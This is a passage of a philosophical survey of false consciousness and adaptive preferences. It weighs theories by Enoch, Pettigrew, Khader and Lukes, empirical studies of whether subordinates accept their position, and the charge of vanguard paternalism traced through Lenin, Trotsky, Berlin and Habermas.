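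Enoch says that one can't define the injustice as the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. This lets him avoid circularity when there is an independent wrong, such as violence or the denial of food. A critic can condemn the beating of disobedient wives without first deciding how much weight to give the wives' preferences. But in Pettigrew's society the only suspected wrong is the upbringing itself, so the charge of circularity seems right there.

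Pettigrew gave his own account in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the Blog of the APA. He thinks the way unjust pressure forms a preference is what matters. Some people come to want what their society demands because anyone who only pretended might slip up and be punished. Others come to want a risky operation that might let them keep working because they are surrounded by books, films and lessons in which a life without work is worthless. He thinks their consent is less than fully effective in both cases, because the pressure left them little room to decide or because they never met another way of thinking.

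Pettigrew contrasts these people with Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of pressure from a partner and from a society that punishes the childless. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenting, and games that once seemed dull become a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers this consent fully effective, because Holt formed the preference by paying attention to what being a parent is like.

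This also explains the activist's case, and seems closer to the truth than a rule about injustice alone. But it is hard to separate what people pay attention to from the pressure they are under. The hungry wife watches her sons eat every day, and may have come to love the sight of their full plates much as Holt came to love the games. Pettigrew would have to ask whether the wife could have paid the same attention and come to a different conclusion, and her own report may not settle that.

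### Khader's objection

The example of the hungry wife comes from Serene Khader, who objects that many preferences that look adaptive are sensible trade-offs among bad options. A wife who eats last may be keeping the goodwill of a husband who could throw her out, or of sons who will have to support her when she is old. She may know what hunger is doing to her and still think that goodwill matters more. An outsider who sees only that she goes hungry could easily conclude that she doesn't value her health.

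Feminist philosophers such as Uma Narayan call such choices "bargaining with patriarchy". Enoch accepts that these choices keep their full claim to protection, and even finds some value of authorship in actively choosing the least bad option. So he and Khader need not disagree in principle. The objection matters because it means his condition applies to fewer cases.

Bargaining and adaptation can also occur together. If a woman has learned to think that her own health counts for little, giving up food in return for security will seem a small sacrifice. Her reasoning may be good even though it starts from a low value that somebody else placed on her health.

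### A woman who turns down a job

In a passage that Lukes quotes, Nussbaum describes a woman who has no property rights, schooling or legal right to divorce, and who can expect a beating if she looks for work outside the home. If this woman says she endorses traditions of modesty and self-denial, Nussbaum doubts that we should treat her statement as the last word. Suppose a clothing workshop offers her a job, and she says she would rather stay at home.

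Someone who could talk safely to a woman who has refused a job might ask whether she would take it if nobody punished her for it. If she says yes, her refusal is a bargain of the kind Khader describes. Her preference hasn't adapted, and neither Elster nor Enoch gives any reason to discount her refusal.

If she says no, she could have come to that answer in several ways. She may have wanted to work when she was younger, seen what happened to wives who did, and come to think that factory women are vulgar. She would then be like Elster's fox, and Enoch and Pettigrew would also be suspicious of her preference. Or she may have believed since childhood that decent women stay at home. Elster's theory doesn't fit this case well, because she never had a larger desire that she then scaled back. Mill's account does fit, and Enoch would discount the preference if her upbringing wronged her.

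Enoch and Pettigrew would disagree about her preference if she first stayed at home out of fear and then, over the years, grew to love running the household. Pettigrew would treat her like Holt and give her preference full weight. Enoch would give it less weight unless she had made it her own, since she has it only because people threatened her. Elster and Enoch would disagree if nobody ever threatened her and she talked herself out of wanting the job because the workshop was too far away. Elster would call her preference adaptive and non-autonomous, while Enoch would find no injustice in its history and would not discount it on that ground.

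How much this matters depends on what someone wants to use her preference for. Her husband might cite it as consent to staying at home. If she is bargaining, she has agreed to stay at home rather than be beaten, which doesn't excuse the threat. If the threat has shaped what she wants, Enoch would say that her agreement lacks the full force of consent, so it doesn't help the husband either. Even then, a recruiter would have very little justification for pushing her into the job, because she still has a claim to the final say and the recruiter can't protect her when she gets home.

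Which history is true matters less for measuring welfare. A survey that asks how satisfied she is may record a contented woman in every one of them, and Sen's warning applies to them all. Even if she fully understands her situation and is bargaining, her choice shows only that she prefers staying at home to being beaten, not that she is well off. A researcher would do better to record whether she has been injured, what she eats and whether she has any money of her own. Even if injustice shaped her choice, her days at home may still be good in other ways, and Enoch's argument doesn't imply that she would be happier at the workshop.

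Misreading her could do the most harm in policy. Pettigrew asks whether adaptive preferences should count when a group combines its members' wishes, but leaves the question open. Suppose officials ask the village's wives whether they want a workshop, and most say no. An official who had read about adaptive preferences might disregard their answers and build it anyway. If the women were bargaining, their answers contained the most important fact about the plan, that wives who took the jobs would get hurt.

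Everyone discussed here could support punishing the men who beat their wives, since the case for punishment doesn't depend on what the women think of paid work. Enoch suggests that the state may have a duty to prevent the unjust conditions that shape people's preferences, even when it has no good reason to interfere with the resulting choices. Officials could then ask the women again whether they want paid work. Those who had been afraid would probably change their answer quickly. A woman who had believed since childhood that wives belong at home might keep saying no for years. Officials could still offer her the job without making her take it.

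## Evidence on whether subordinates accept their position

A false consciousness argument needs evidence that subordinates really accept their position (premise 1), and that the power of those who gain from that position made them accept it (premise 3). Historians and social scientists who study serfs, miners or whole electorates have the same difficulty getting this evidence as the official who asks a village's wives about a workshop.

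### Tilly's list

In 1991 Charles Tilly listed possible reasons why dominated people comply, and Lukes adopted the list. The reasons bear on the premises in different ways. Secret resisters don't accept their position, and people held back by force or lack of means need not accept it either. People who get enough in return may accept it knowingly. Others may be unaware of their true interests, which Tilly said could result from mystification, repression, or a lack of alternative ideas. Mystification and repression require someone to carry them out, but people can lack alternative ideas simply because nobody they know has thought of any. In that case premise 3 is false, even though they are mistaken about their interests.

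The pursuit of esteem, also on Tilly's list, can help keep people in subordinate positions. Paul Willis gives an example in *Learning to Labour* (1977), a study of working-class boys in an English industrial town. They mocked their teachers and did not believe that exam passes would get them good jobs. Defying the school won them their friends' respect but left them with little except manual work. Someone who knew only what jobs they ended up in might have guessed that the school had taught them to accept a low position.

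### Collective action without false beliefs

In *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self-defeating Behavior*, Heath (2000) argues that Marx was wrong to blame irrationality for people's part in their own oppression. Heath thinks most oppressive practices survive because each person responds sensibly to what everyone else does. He adds that this explanation is less insulting than the Marxist one, and that people sometimes reject a critical theory just to show that they can think for themselves.

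The reasoning resembles Rosen's argument about the gunman's hostages. Barrett sets it out as two games in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*. In each, a worker ranks four possible outcomes of a revolt from best (1) to worst (4).

| Outcome | Free rider | Conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| The others revolt and she stays at home | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone revolts | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody revolts | 3 | 3 |
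| She revolts alone | 4 | 4 |

Workers can fail to revolt without being wrong about the regime. A free rider does better by staying at home whatever the others do, so if all the workers are free riders, nobody revolts, although each would prefer a general revolt to none. A conditional cooperator will join if she expects the others to, so workers like her could succeed, but they also stay at home if they have no way to reassure one another.

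Barrett accepts that Heath's explanation fits many cases but denies that Heath has shown it fits most. False beliefs can determine how people rank outcomes. In one of Barrett's examples, two arrested friends would each keep quiet to protect the other, but the police persuade them that they are enemies, and each then prefers to betray the other. Exposing the lie would restore their preferences and make cooperation possible. A factory owner could prevent a strike in the same way by convincing two groups of workers that they were enemies. False beliefs can also hide options, so that people never consider an outcome they would have preferred.

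*Ideology vs. Collective Action*, an article in the philosophy journal Erkenntnis, concludes that one has to choose between the two explanations case by case. That seems right, and they lead to different expectations. If people put up with a regime only because they can't coordinate, they should complain about it whenever it is safe, since complaining to a trusted friend requires no coordination. If they praise it even then, the inability to coordinate alone doesn't explain why they put up with it.

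### What people say behind their masters' backs

The political scientist James Scott collected evidence of such private complaints in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). The book's epigraph is an Ethiopian proverb: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." Scott calls what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say among themselves the hidden transcript.

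Scott found hidden transcripts in slave quarters, taverns, fairs and secret religious meetings, where people celebrated bandits and hoped for the return of a prophet. He also found disguised criticism in public, in jokes, rumours, songs and folktales. Historians usually have only the public transcript, because that is what the powerful saw and wrote down, so they will tend to conclude that serfs were contented whether or not they were.

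Scott distinguishes a thick theory of false consciousness, in which subordinates actively believe in the values that justify their position, from a thin one, in which they merely think it is natural and unavoidable. He rejects both for slavery, serfdom and untouchability. His argument against the thin theory is that slaves and peasants imagined a world without masters, or one with the ranks reversed. They also rose up fairly often and almost always lost, so he thinks that if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful.

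A rebellion shows that the rebels were not resigned to their position, but it is little evidence of what their neighbours thought. If fifty peasants on an estate of a thousand burn down the manor, the other 950 may be frightened, loyal or resigned.

Scott allows exceptions. People may accept a low rank if they expect to rise out of it, like an apprentice who hopes to have his own apprentices one day. They may also come to accept it where they have no private space, as in some thought-reform camps.

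Lukes objects that most of Scott's evidence comes from societies that used open coercion. Scott suggests that coercion makes willing compliance less likely, because someone who obeys under threat needs no other reason to. If so, Scott looked for belief where he was least likely to find it, and his results don't easily apply to a modern office or a marriage. Lukes also objects that Scott assumes compliance is tactical where direct evidence is missing. A folktale about a rabbit that outwits a fox could be a coded insult to the master, but it could also be just a good story. Lukes asks about "all the unwise peasants", and cites another critic, Farber, who argues that the same person can both pretend and believe.

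People can also respond to weakness by coming to value it, which is neither pretence nor resignation. Lukes cites Friedrich Nietzsche's account of how slaves in the Roman Empire turned their condition into a morality, calling impotence goodness and anxious submission humility. As Lukes says, this is polemic rather than history. But if anything like it happened, the slaves sincerely held values that made submission easier. Premise 3 would still describe them poorly, because they had created those values themselves, partly out of hatred for their masters.

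### Peasants and miners

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argue that ruling ideas have mostly influenced the rulers. Feudal landowners needed legitimate heirs to keep their estates together, so teachings about honour and chastity mattered a good deal to them. The Church had much less success persuading peasants. The three sociologists think people in modern capitalism go to work mainly because they need the wages.

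Lukes considers this effective against the claim that a shared ideology absorbed whole subordinate classes, but he denies that it rules out beliefs being shaped in many particular places. He is right, since a theory can fail for the English working class as a whole and still hold for one town.

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) applies Lukes' three dimensions to a coal-mining valley in Appalachia. A British company had bought most of the land there in the late nineteenth century. The valley's residents were very poor and for long periods hardly protested. Gaventa argues that the dimensions build on each other. Miners who lose repeatedly stop trying, and after a generation or two their withdrawal becomes a habit that outsiders can mistake for consent.

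Gaventa's study is one of the more convincing accounts of how power might produce resignation, because it describes the earlier defeats. But a miner who expects to lose because his father lost has learned from experience, and he may be right. His belief becomes false only if the company's power weakens and he doesn't notice. Scott concedes that the study supports both the thick and the thin theory of false consciousness, though he thinks his own account of hidden resistance adds something it lacks.

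### Do the disadvantaged defend the system most?

Psychologists have used surveys to study whether subordinates accept their position. In *The Role of Stereotyping in System-Justification and the Production of False Consciousness* (1994), John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji drew on earlier research to propose that people tend to justify existing arrangements, even against their own interests. For example, a woman in a low-status group might believe the stereotype that her group is lazy, because it seems to explain the group's poverty.

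In 2003, Jost and three colleagues argued that the people a system harms most may sometimes defend it more strongly than the people who benefit from it. They reasoned that living under a system that harms you is uncomfortable, that deciding the system is fair can relieve this discomfort, and that the people harmed most have the most discomfort to relieve. Some American survey data fitted this argument, with low-income respondents more likely than richer ones to say that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard.

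Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested the claim on much more data, covering many years in the United States and countries throughout the world. The disadvantaged usually supported the system less, on average, than other people did, or to practically the same degree. Brandt also tested whether the predicted pattern depended on the level of inequality or civil liberties, and found weak, null or contrary results. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance on behalf of the system*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records Brandt's study as a failed replication of the 2003 study.

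Later results mostly point the same way. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020) used 66 samples from 30 countries (12,788 people) and found that those who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as more legitimate. In a New Zealand survey of 6,162 people, however, Asians and Pacific Islanders rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, though Māori gave the political system the least support of any group. Ten years after Brandt's study, Kesberg, Brandt and colleagues were still testing the prediction, which they call paradoxical, in *Finding (dis)advantaged system justifiers* (2023).

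The failure of the bold claim does only limited damage to false consciousness arguments. Suppose 60 percent of rich people and 40 percent of poor people call the economy fair. Brandt usually found this pattern, with approval higher among the rich, and the 40 percent still need explaining. But even if the poor had defended the system most, premise 3 would not have followed, because Jost and his colleagues hold that people talk themselves into approval for comfort, without anyone having to persuade them.

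It is also unclear whether people who agree with such survey questions are approving of the system as it is or as it should be. According to *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013), Americans of every status endorsed the system's ideals more to promote an ideal system than to defend the actual one. Low-status people were more likely than high-status people to notice the gap between the two. A cleaner who agrees that hard work brings success may be describing how America ought to be.

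### Giving students an uncensored internet

Surveys of this kind compare people who differ in many ways. An experiment can come closer to Lukes' relevant counterfactual by removing some of the power exercised over people and seeing what they then think. Chen and Yang (2018) did this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group of the students a free tool for getting round China's internet censorship, and followed the students for 18 months.

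Only 55 percent of the students activated the tool, and almost none of those used it to read blocked news sites, so access alone had almost no effect. By comparison, 86 percent of the students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week, so they were not just ignoring free offers.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to look at foreign news for four months. They sent newsletters, which had little effect, and then four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. These students kept reading after the payments stopped, and when the free subscription ran out, about 23 percent paid to renew it.

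Their opinions changed as well. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower than that of other students on a scale from 0 to 10. They were more likely to think that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change, and the share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21.1 percent among other students. They were no more likely to report joining protests. Another group received the same newsletters and quizzes but not the tool. This group hardly differed from students who received none of these, so the encouragement alone did not cause the changes.

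Before handing out the tool, Chen and Yang used a list experiment to check whether the students had held these opinions all along and hidden them. They gave some students four harmless statements and others the same four plus "I completely trust the central government of China", and asked only how many statements each student agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages shows what share agree with the sensitive statement without revealing any individual's answer. By this method, 69.7 percent did not completely trust the government. When asked directly, 68.9 percent said so, which suggests that very few students were hiding their distrust.

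So the experiment mainly shows that the students lacked information, partly because of the state, and that their opinions depended on this lack. Unlike the Czechs who spoke up in 1968, these students didn't look at what the censors had been hiding until somebody paid them to.

The students' lack of interest in foreign news could itself have been shaped by power. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn from such news. In Connolly's terms, they had now tried both the censored and the uncensored internet, and many preferred the uncensored one. But it is less certain that the state caused their lack of interest. Paying subscribers to The New York Times in the United States spend only about 13 minutes a week on its website, and Chen and Yang say that a similar push might increase news reading in countries without censorship.

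The newly informed students were not always more accurate, either. Asked to predict where the Shanghai stock index would end 2017, they guessed 3,046 on average, while other students guessed about 3,360. It ended at 3,307. Benton had warned that removing one source of pressure may only expose people to another, and these students had spent months reading one foreign newspaper because researchers paid them to. Their new opinions are good evidence that censorship made a difference, but weaker evidence of what they would think if nobody were influencing them.

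### A new politics textbook

The nineteenth-century schoolbooks don't show what their readers came to believe. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether textbooks changed students' beliefs in modern China by comparing students taught from old and new ones. The government introduced a new high school politics curriculum between 2004 and 2010, and provinces adopted it in different years. Its stated purpose was to form "a correct worldview" in students.

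Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. The students' high school textbooks were not assigned at random, but those who entered high school one year apart in the same province could have had entirely different books. This let the researchers check whether opinions changed abruptly between those entry years, after allowing for differences between provinces and between year groups.

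Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations was no higher, so the books had not made them more trusting in general. Support for protecting the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction from what the government wanted, though not by a statistically significant amount, and the students' political activity did not clearly change.

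Where the books changed students' opinions, the shift was about 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle to somewhere between the 54th and 58th percentile. This modest shift lasted into university, even though the students had every reason to know that the Communist Party wrote the books.

This is the most direct evidence for premise 3, since a government set out to change certain opinions and some of them changed as it wished. It is also evidence against Elster's doubt that rulers can deliberately produce states of mind that suit them, though he was writing about resignation and these students learned trust. Kogelmann, in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, rejects the view that ruling ideas spread because the rulers control schools, churches and news agencies, and suggests instead that the ideas spread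 because believing them is good for the oppressed. Schools evidently have some influence, but an effect of this size could not by itself explain why a whole population accepts its government.

Cantoni and colleagues compared two official curricula, so they can't say what students would think if the Party had written neither. They also relied on what students told them, but answers varied widely, which suggests that students were not all repeating an approved line, and Chen and Yang found little self-censorship among similar students. The study doesn't show that the new opinions were false or bad for the people who held them. Finding out whether someone who now thinks bribery is less common is mistaken would require evidence about bribery itself.

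### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

In Saudi Arabia, husbands usually have the final word on whether their wives take a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had agreed.

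The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their group. All the men chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among men who had not heard the figure, 23 percent chose the service, and hearing it raised this share by 9 percentage points. Three to five months later, 6 percent of the uninformed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, and the share was 10 percentage points higher among the informed men. The study was too small to show whether more wives found work.

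A national survey of about 1,500 men gave similar results, with 82 percent in favour and 92 percent underestimating the support. Support was 80 percent in a list experiment, so the men do not seem to have changed their answers to please the researchers.

This hidden dissent differs from the kind Scott described. Scott's peasants knew what their neighbours thought of the lord, whereas these men rarely discussed women's work with friends and relatives, and the men who discussed it least were the most mistaken. Finlayson attributed the same kind of error, a false belief about other people's opinions, to the mass media. Bursztyn and colleagues show that such an error can hold people back, but they don't show that anyone in power spread it. It may result more from people not discussing the subject than from propaganda.

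The men also had power over their wives. A second experiment gives more evidence about the women. A survey company had a list of about 300 women interested in telephone interviewing from home. It offered them a choice between that job and a similar one in shopping malls that paid 20 percent more, and told a randomly chosen group of them about the 82 percent. Of the women who had not heard the figure, 18 percent chose the malls. Hearing the figure raised that share by 15 percentage points, and more of the informed women turned up for the work.

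Some of the women who would otherwise have chosen to work from home were therefore responding to the disapproval they expected from men. They were bargaining in the way Khader describes, but they overestimated how much men would disapprove. About two-thirds of the informed women still chose to work from home, and the experiment doesn't show whether they found it more convenient, had husbands who objected, or thought it improper for women to work in malls.

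Agreeing that women "should be allowed" to work is also a weak form of support, since a man can believe that and still want his own wife at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a later survey of male and female students in Riyadh. The survey largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's work, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family.

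### One answer, several explanations

Nobody has measured how often each of Tilly's answers is correct in a representative sample of dominated groups. Scott gives many examples of hidden dissent, mostly from societies with open coercion, and Bursztyn and colleagues add an experimental one. The best evidence that a government has changed what people believe comes from two studies of Chinese students, most of them at elite universities and so far from the most oppressed people in China. Neither study covers early childhood, as a test of the hungry wife case would need to.

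Surveys alone can't show whether subordinates accept their position. A farm worker who tells an interviewer that the government is run for everyone's benefit may be afraid that the interviewer will report her. She may be describing how things should be, or consoling herself, or she may not know that a minister sold the village's water rights to his cousin. She may also be right, if the government has just built a clinic and a road.

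A researcher can separate some of these possibilities by changing how the question is asked or what the worker knows. If a list experiment shows much less agreement among workers like her than direct questions do, many of them are probably afraid. If news of the water sale changes her mind, she lacked information, and the researcher could then ask who had kept it from her. If she gives the same answer in private after hearing about the sale, she may have judged the government fairly, or she may have learned as a child never to think badly of it. To tell which, the researcher would need to know how the government treats people like her and what similar workers who grew up without that lesson think.

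## The charge of vanguard paternalism and the replies to it

Showing that the farm worker is wrong about her government, and that its schools taught her to be, doesn't settle what anyone may do about it. Critics of false consciousness arguments fear vanguard paternalism, in which a few people who claim to know better overrule others. Their usual example is Vladimir Lenin's revolutionary party in Russia.

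### Lenin on consciousness from outside

Lenin wrote *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) when Russia had no parliament and its socialists worked underground. He thought the strikes of the 1890s were a great advance on earlier revolts, in which desperate workers had smashed machinery, because the strikers made definite demands and timed their action carefully. But he said the strikers did not and could not see that their interests conflicted with the whole political and social system. That understanding "would have to be brought to them from without". He claimed that the working class could get only as far as forming unions and demanding labour laws by its own efforts. Socialist theory came from educated members of the propertied classes, including Marx and Engels.

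Lenin supports this with a long quotation from Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German socialists, who wrote that the vehicle of science is "not the proletariat, but the bourgeois intelligentsia". Lenin adds that workers can have only bourgeois or socialist ideology. He argues that a movement left to itself will drift towards bourgeois ideology, because it is older and better developed and has far more means of reaching people, and concludes that the party's task is "to combat spontaneity".

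Lenin uses "from without" in two senses in *What Is to Be Done?* In the passage on the strikes, it means from people outside the working class. Later, it means from outside the quarrel between workers and employers. A metalworker who reads about how the police treat students and peasants learns something "from without" in this later sense, even if another metalworker wrote the article, and this is ordinary political education. The claim that only intellectuals could have produced socialist theory is more doubtful, and Lenin partly withdraws it in a footnote, where he accepts that workers such as the tailor Wilhelm Weitling had a part in it.

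Neither meaning gives anyone the right to overrule workers. A union that invites a doctor to explain lung disease also gets knowledge from outside, but its members can still vote as they like.

The historian Lars Lih denies that Lenin looked down on workers. Lih (2010), in *Scotching the myths about Lenin's 'What is to be done'*, points to a chapter in which Lenin asks why workers have reacted so little to police brutality and censorship. Lenin blames the party for not telling them about these abuses, and predicts that even "the very simplest worker" will want to respond once he hears of them. Lih thinks Lenin wrote the more notorious chapters at top speed, often borrowing his opponents' terms, and notes that Lenin later admitted he had expressed himself badly. In *An interview with Lars T. Lih on Kautsky, Lenin, and Trotsky*, by Carlebach and Jacobs (2023), Lih blames the usual reading of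 *What Is to Be Done?* on the Cold War, when an American textbook told students to read the book to understand Khrushchev.

Marot (2014) rejects Lih's account of Lenin in 1917 but credits him with destroying the textbook interpretation. Robert Mayer, in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2010), also prefers Lih's Lenin to the mythical one, but thinks Lih misjudges how much Lenin worried about workers. Alan Shandro had already argued, in *Consciousness from without* (1995), that Lenin's claim is consistent with the Marxist principle that workers must free themselves.

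Lih is probably right that Lenin expected workers to respond. But a leader who is sure people will agree once they hear his message has to decide what to do if they hear it and still disagree. In November 1917, just after seizing power, Lenin's party won about a quarter of the votes for a Constituent Assembly, and in January it shut the assembly down. Lenin argued that the candidate lists were out of date and that the interests of the revolution ranked above the assembly's formal rights. Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born leader of the German left, replied from prison that if the results were out of date, the remedy was a new election.

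### Luxemburg and Trotsky in 1904

Luxemburg had been criticising Lenin since 1904, the year after his party split and he called for much tighter central control. In *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy*, she wrote that his plan would make the Central Committee "the only thinking element in the party". She thought nothing in the committee's record justified this. The Petersburg strikes of 1896, the student demonstrations of 1901 and the general strike in Rostov in 1903 had each changed the movement's tactics, and party leaders had played hardly any part in starting them. She also rejected the idea that a committee could hold power by "tacit delegation" until enough workers were ready to run the party themselves.

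Lenin replied that he was defending principles any party needs rather than one system of organisation against another, and Lih calls Luxemburg's version of Lenin's views a caricature. But her objection to tacit delegation is sound whoever the target is, because people who have said nothing have not delegated anything.

Leon Trotsky attacked Lenin in the same year. Geras notes in *Classical Marxism and Proletarian Representation* that Trotsky and Luxemburg both argued in the name of workers' own activity. In *Our Political Tasks*, Trotsky describes how the party's local committee helped to get two reactionaries expelled from a congress on technical education in St Petersburg. When a propagandist reported this to a group of workers, one of them stood up and asked, "But what are we going to do now?" Others were sorry that it had happened without them. Trotsky says the committee should have drafted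 a resolution, discussed it in workers' circles and collected signatures in the form of crosses. The congress would then have had to answer several thousand workers. Instead the committee had acted "in the place of the proletariat", which Trotsky called substitutionism.

He predicted that the habit would spread upwards inside the party. The party organisation would substitute itself for the party, the Central Committee for the organisation, and finally a dictator for the Central Committee.

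Trotsky accepted nearly all of the theory of false consciousness, including that workers had objective interests, that Marxist theory had identified them, and that many workers did not yet see them. But he denied that this entitled a party to act on those interests as if workers had already endorsed them, which he compared to cashing a cheque at the bank of history. He thought a party could rely only on what workers consciously wanted, and that its job was to help them come more quickly to want what was in their interests.

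By 1921 he had accepted it. He was then one of the most powerful men in Russia, and he argued at a party congress that the party must keep its dictatorship even when it clashed with the passing moods of the workers.

### Berlin on coercing the real self

Isaiah Berlin gave the charge its best-known philosophical form in "Two Concepts of Liberty", a 1958 Oxford lecture. He distinguished negative liberty, the area in which a person can act without interference from others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master.

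Berlin thought positive liberty was a decent ideal that was unusually easy to abuse. People say they are slaves to their passions, which suggests a higher self that ought to be in charge. Philosophers identify this higher self with reason, and political leaders identify reason with something larger than the individual, such as a nation, a class or a party. A leader can then force people to do what he thinks best and tell them he is carrying out their own true wishes.

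Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justifiable, for example for the sake of public health, when they would pursue it themselves if they knew more. He objected to the claim that what someone would choose if he were different is what he actually chooses, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". An official who admits that he vaccinated a man by force has to justify the coercion, but he can avoid doing so by claiming that the man's real self agreed.

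This is a very good argument against impersonation, but one can make a false consciousness argument without impersonating anyone. If Enoch is right, the hungry wife's wish to give up her food has less authority than other wishes, but it doesn't follow that she wishes to eat. Anyone who made her eat would still be overruling her, whatever they called it.

Berlin did not think that wants should always be taken at face value either. In the same lecture he imagines a tyrant who conditions his subjects until they no longer want anything he forbids. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, the tyrant would have set them free, which Berlin thought absurd. He preferred to measure freedom by the options open to people, whether or not they want to use them.

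### Hay on dupes

The political scientist Colin Hay made a different complaint in 1997. Lukes quotes him as objecting to the "deeply condescending conception of the social subject as an ideological dupe", in which an enlightened academic looks down from an ivory tower at people who cannot see their own interests.

Lukes accepts the criticisms that Marxists care only about class and that party secretaries have been too sure of themselves in telling others what their interests are. But he defends judging from outside whether power has misled someone. Mill, a liberal, made this kind of judgment when he wrote about the upbringing of women.

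Lukes seems right about that. Condescension and paternalism are also separate faults. A professor can think voters are fools without ever interfering with them, and an official who respects villagers can still knock down their houses for their own good. An insulting theory can also be true. People who lose their savings to a fraud have been duped, and denying it would not be kind to them. A critic can at least reduce the insult by admitting that the same thing could have happened to him.

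### The charge step by step

The reasoning that the critics fear goes like this:

1. Power has left people mistaken about their interests.
2. They cannot see the mistake unaided.
3. Someone else can see it.
4. So that person may act against what they say they want.

"Unaided" in step 2 can be read in two ways. If people could see the mistake with some help, the obvious response is to help them. If they could not see it even with help, because power has shaped their standards of judgment too, then step 3 is much harder to believe, since the critic grew up in the same society.

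Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion does not follow. The philosopher David Estlund puts the objection as a question to the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An accountant may see that a client is ruining himself and will never admit it, but being right about his money doesn't entitle her to take over his bank account. She could take it over if he had signed it over to her, or if a court had found him unable to manage his affairs and appointed her.

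So the argument needs a separate premise about authority. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gives a case where one is easy to supply. A man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize him and pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. The interference serves the man's own aim and lasts only a moment, and he can hear the reason for it afterwards. This case does not justify the authority of a party that intends to govern for decades against people who have heard its reasons and rejected them.

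Most defenders of false consciousness arguments could accept all this and reply that they never claimed such authority, but part of the charge still holds. Rulers normally find out that they are hurting people because the people complain. A ruler who treats complaints as symptoms of false consciousness no longer learns from them, and if he also treats agreement as a sign of enlightenment, then, as Polsby warned, nothing anybody says can show that he is wrong.

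Soviet psychiatrists sometimes treated political dissent as a symptom of mental illness. In 1969 psychiatrists in Moscow examined General Petro Grigorenko, who had been campaigning for the right of the deported Crimean Tatars to go home. They diagnosed a paranoid disorder and listed his "reformist ideas" as part of it. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the country found no mental illness.

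An elected government with every right to govern could make the same mistake, so adding a premise about authority does not fix it. Accepting every objection would not fix it either, because some objections come from people who have been misled. A more workable rule is that a critic may discount an objection only for reasons that would hold even if the person had never objected. For example, a critic could discount a man's opinion of a product because he took it from a pamphlet the manufacturer paid for, but not because he disagrees with the critic.

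### Lukes on power used for someone's own good

In 1974, Lukes considered whether A can exercise power over B in B's real interests. For example, a health officer might close a contaminated well over the protests of villagers who like the water.

One possible answer is that the officer has "short-term power" over the villagers. At present the officer and the villagers want different things, but once the villagers recognise that the water was making them ill, the conflict disappears and so does the power. Lukes calls such power "self-annihilating". The other possible answer is that the villagers have a real interest in their own autonomy, so overriding their protests cannot be in their real interests, however bad the water is.

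Lukes was attracted to the answer from autonomy, which he called an anarchist defence, but inclined towards short-term power. He feared that the answer from autonomy would count almost every successful influence over someone who resists as an exercise of power. He recognised that talk of short-term power could excuse tyranny, and to guard against this he relied on his rule that B, not A, identifies B's real interests.

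The safeguard is weaker than it looks, because Lukes does not say when B has to choose. If the villagers agree before the officer acts, he is not overruling anyone. If they decide afterwards, he has already overruled them, and their later agreement shows at most that he was right about the water. It can't have given him authority at the time. The villagers may also never agree, and the idea of short-term power sets no limit on how long he may wait for them to do so. If they do agree, it may be because he runs the school and has taught them to.

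The answer from autonomy is better than Lukes allowed if autonomy is one interest among several, as his 2005 view implies. In that case, the officer has served the villagers' interest in health but damaged their interest in running their own affairs. He must justify that damage, and perhaps he can if children are dying and the village has no other way to keep them from the well.

### The test of free assent

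The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted the people a theory is about to have a say in whether it is true. His model, in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), was psychoanalysis, which had already faced the charge that it treats objections as symptoms. In 1937 Sigmund Freud discussed critics who said analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose" by taking a patient's acceptance of an interpretation as proof that it is right and his rejection as resistance. Freud replied that an analyst should trust neither answer but wait to see what the patient remembers or says next. Habermas concluded that an interpretation is confirmed only when the patient can use it to understand and carry on with his own life.

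Geuss develops this idea for theories of society in *The Idea of a Critical Theory*. On his reconstruction, a theory that people are deluded must fit the ordinary evidence, as any theory must, and those people must be ready to accept it on reflection, without coercion or manipulation. If mill workers learn that the owner has been paying the preacher, think it over among themselves and conclude that the preacher misled them, the theory meets both conditions.

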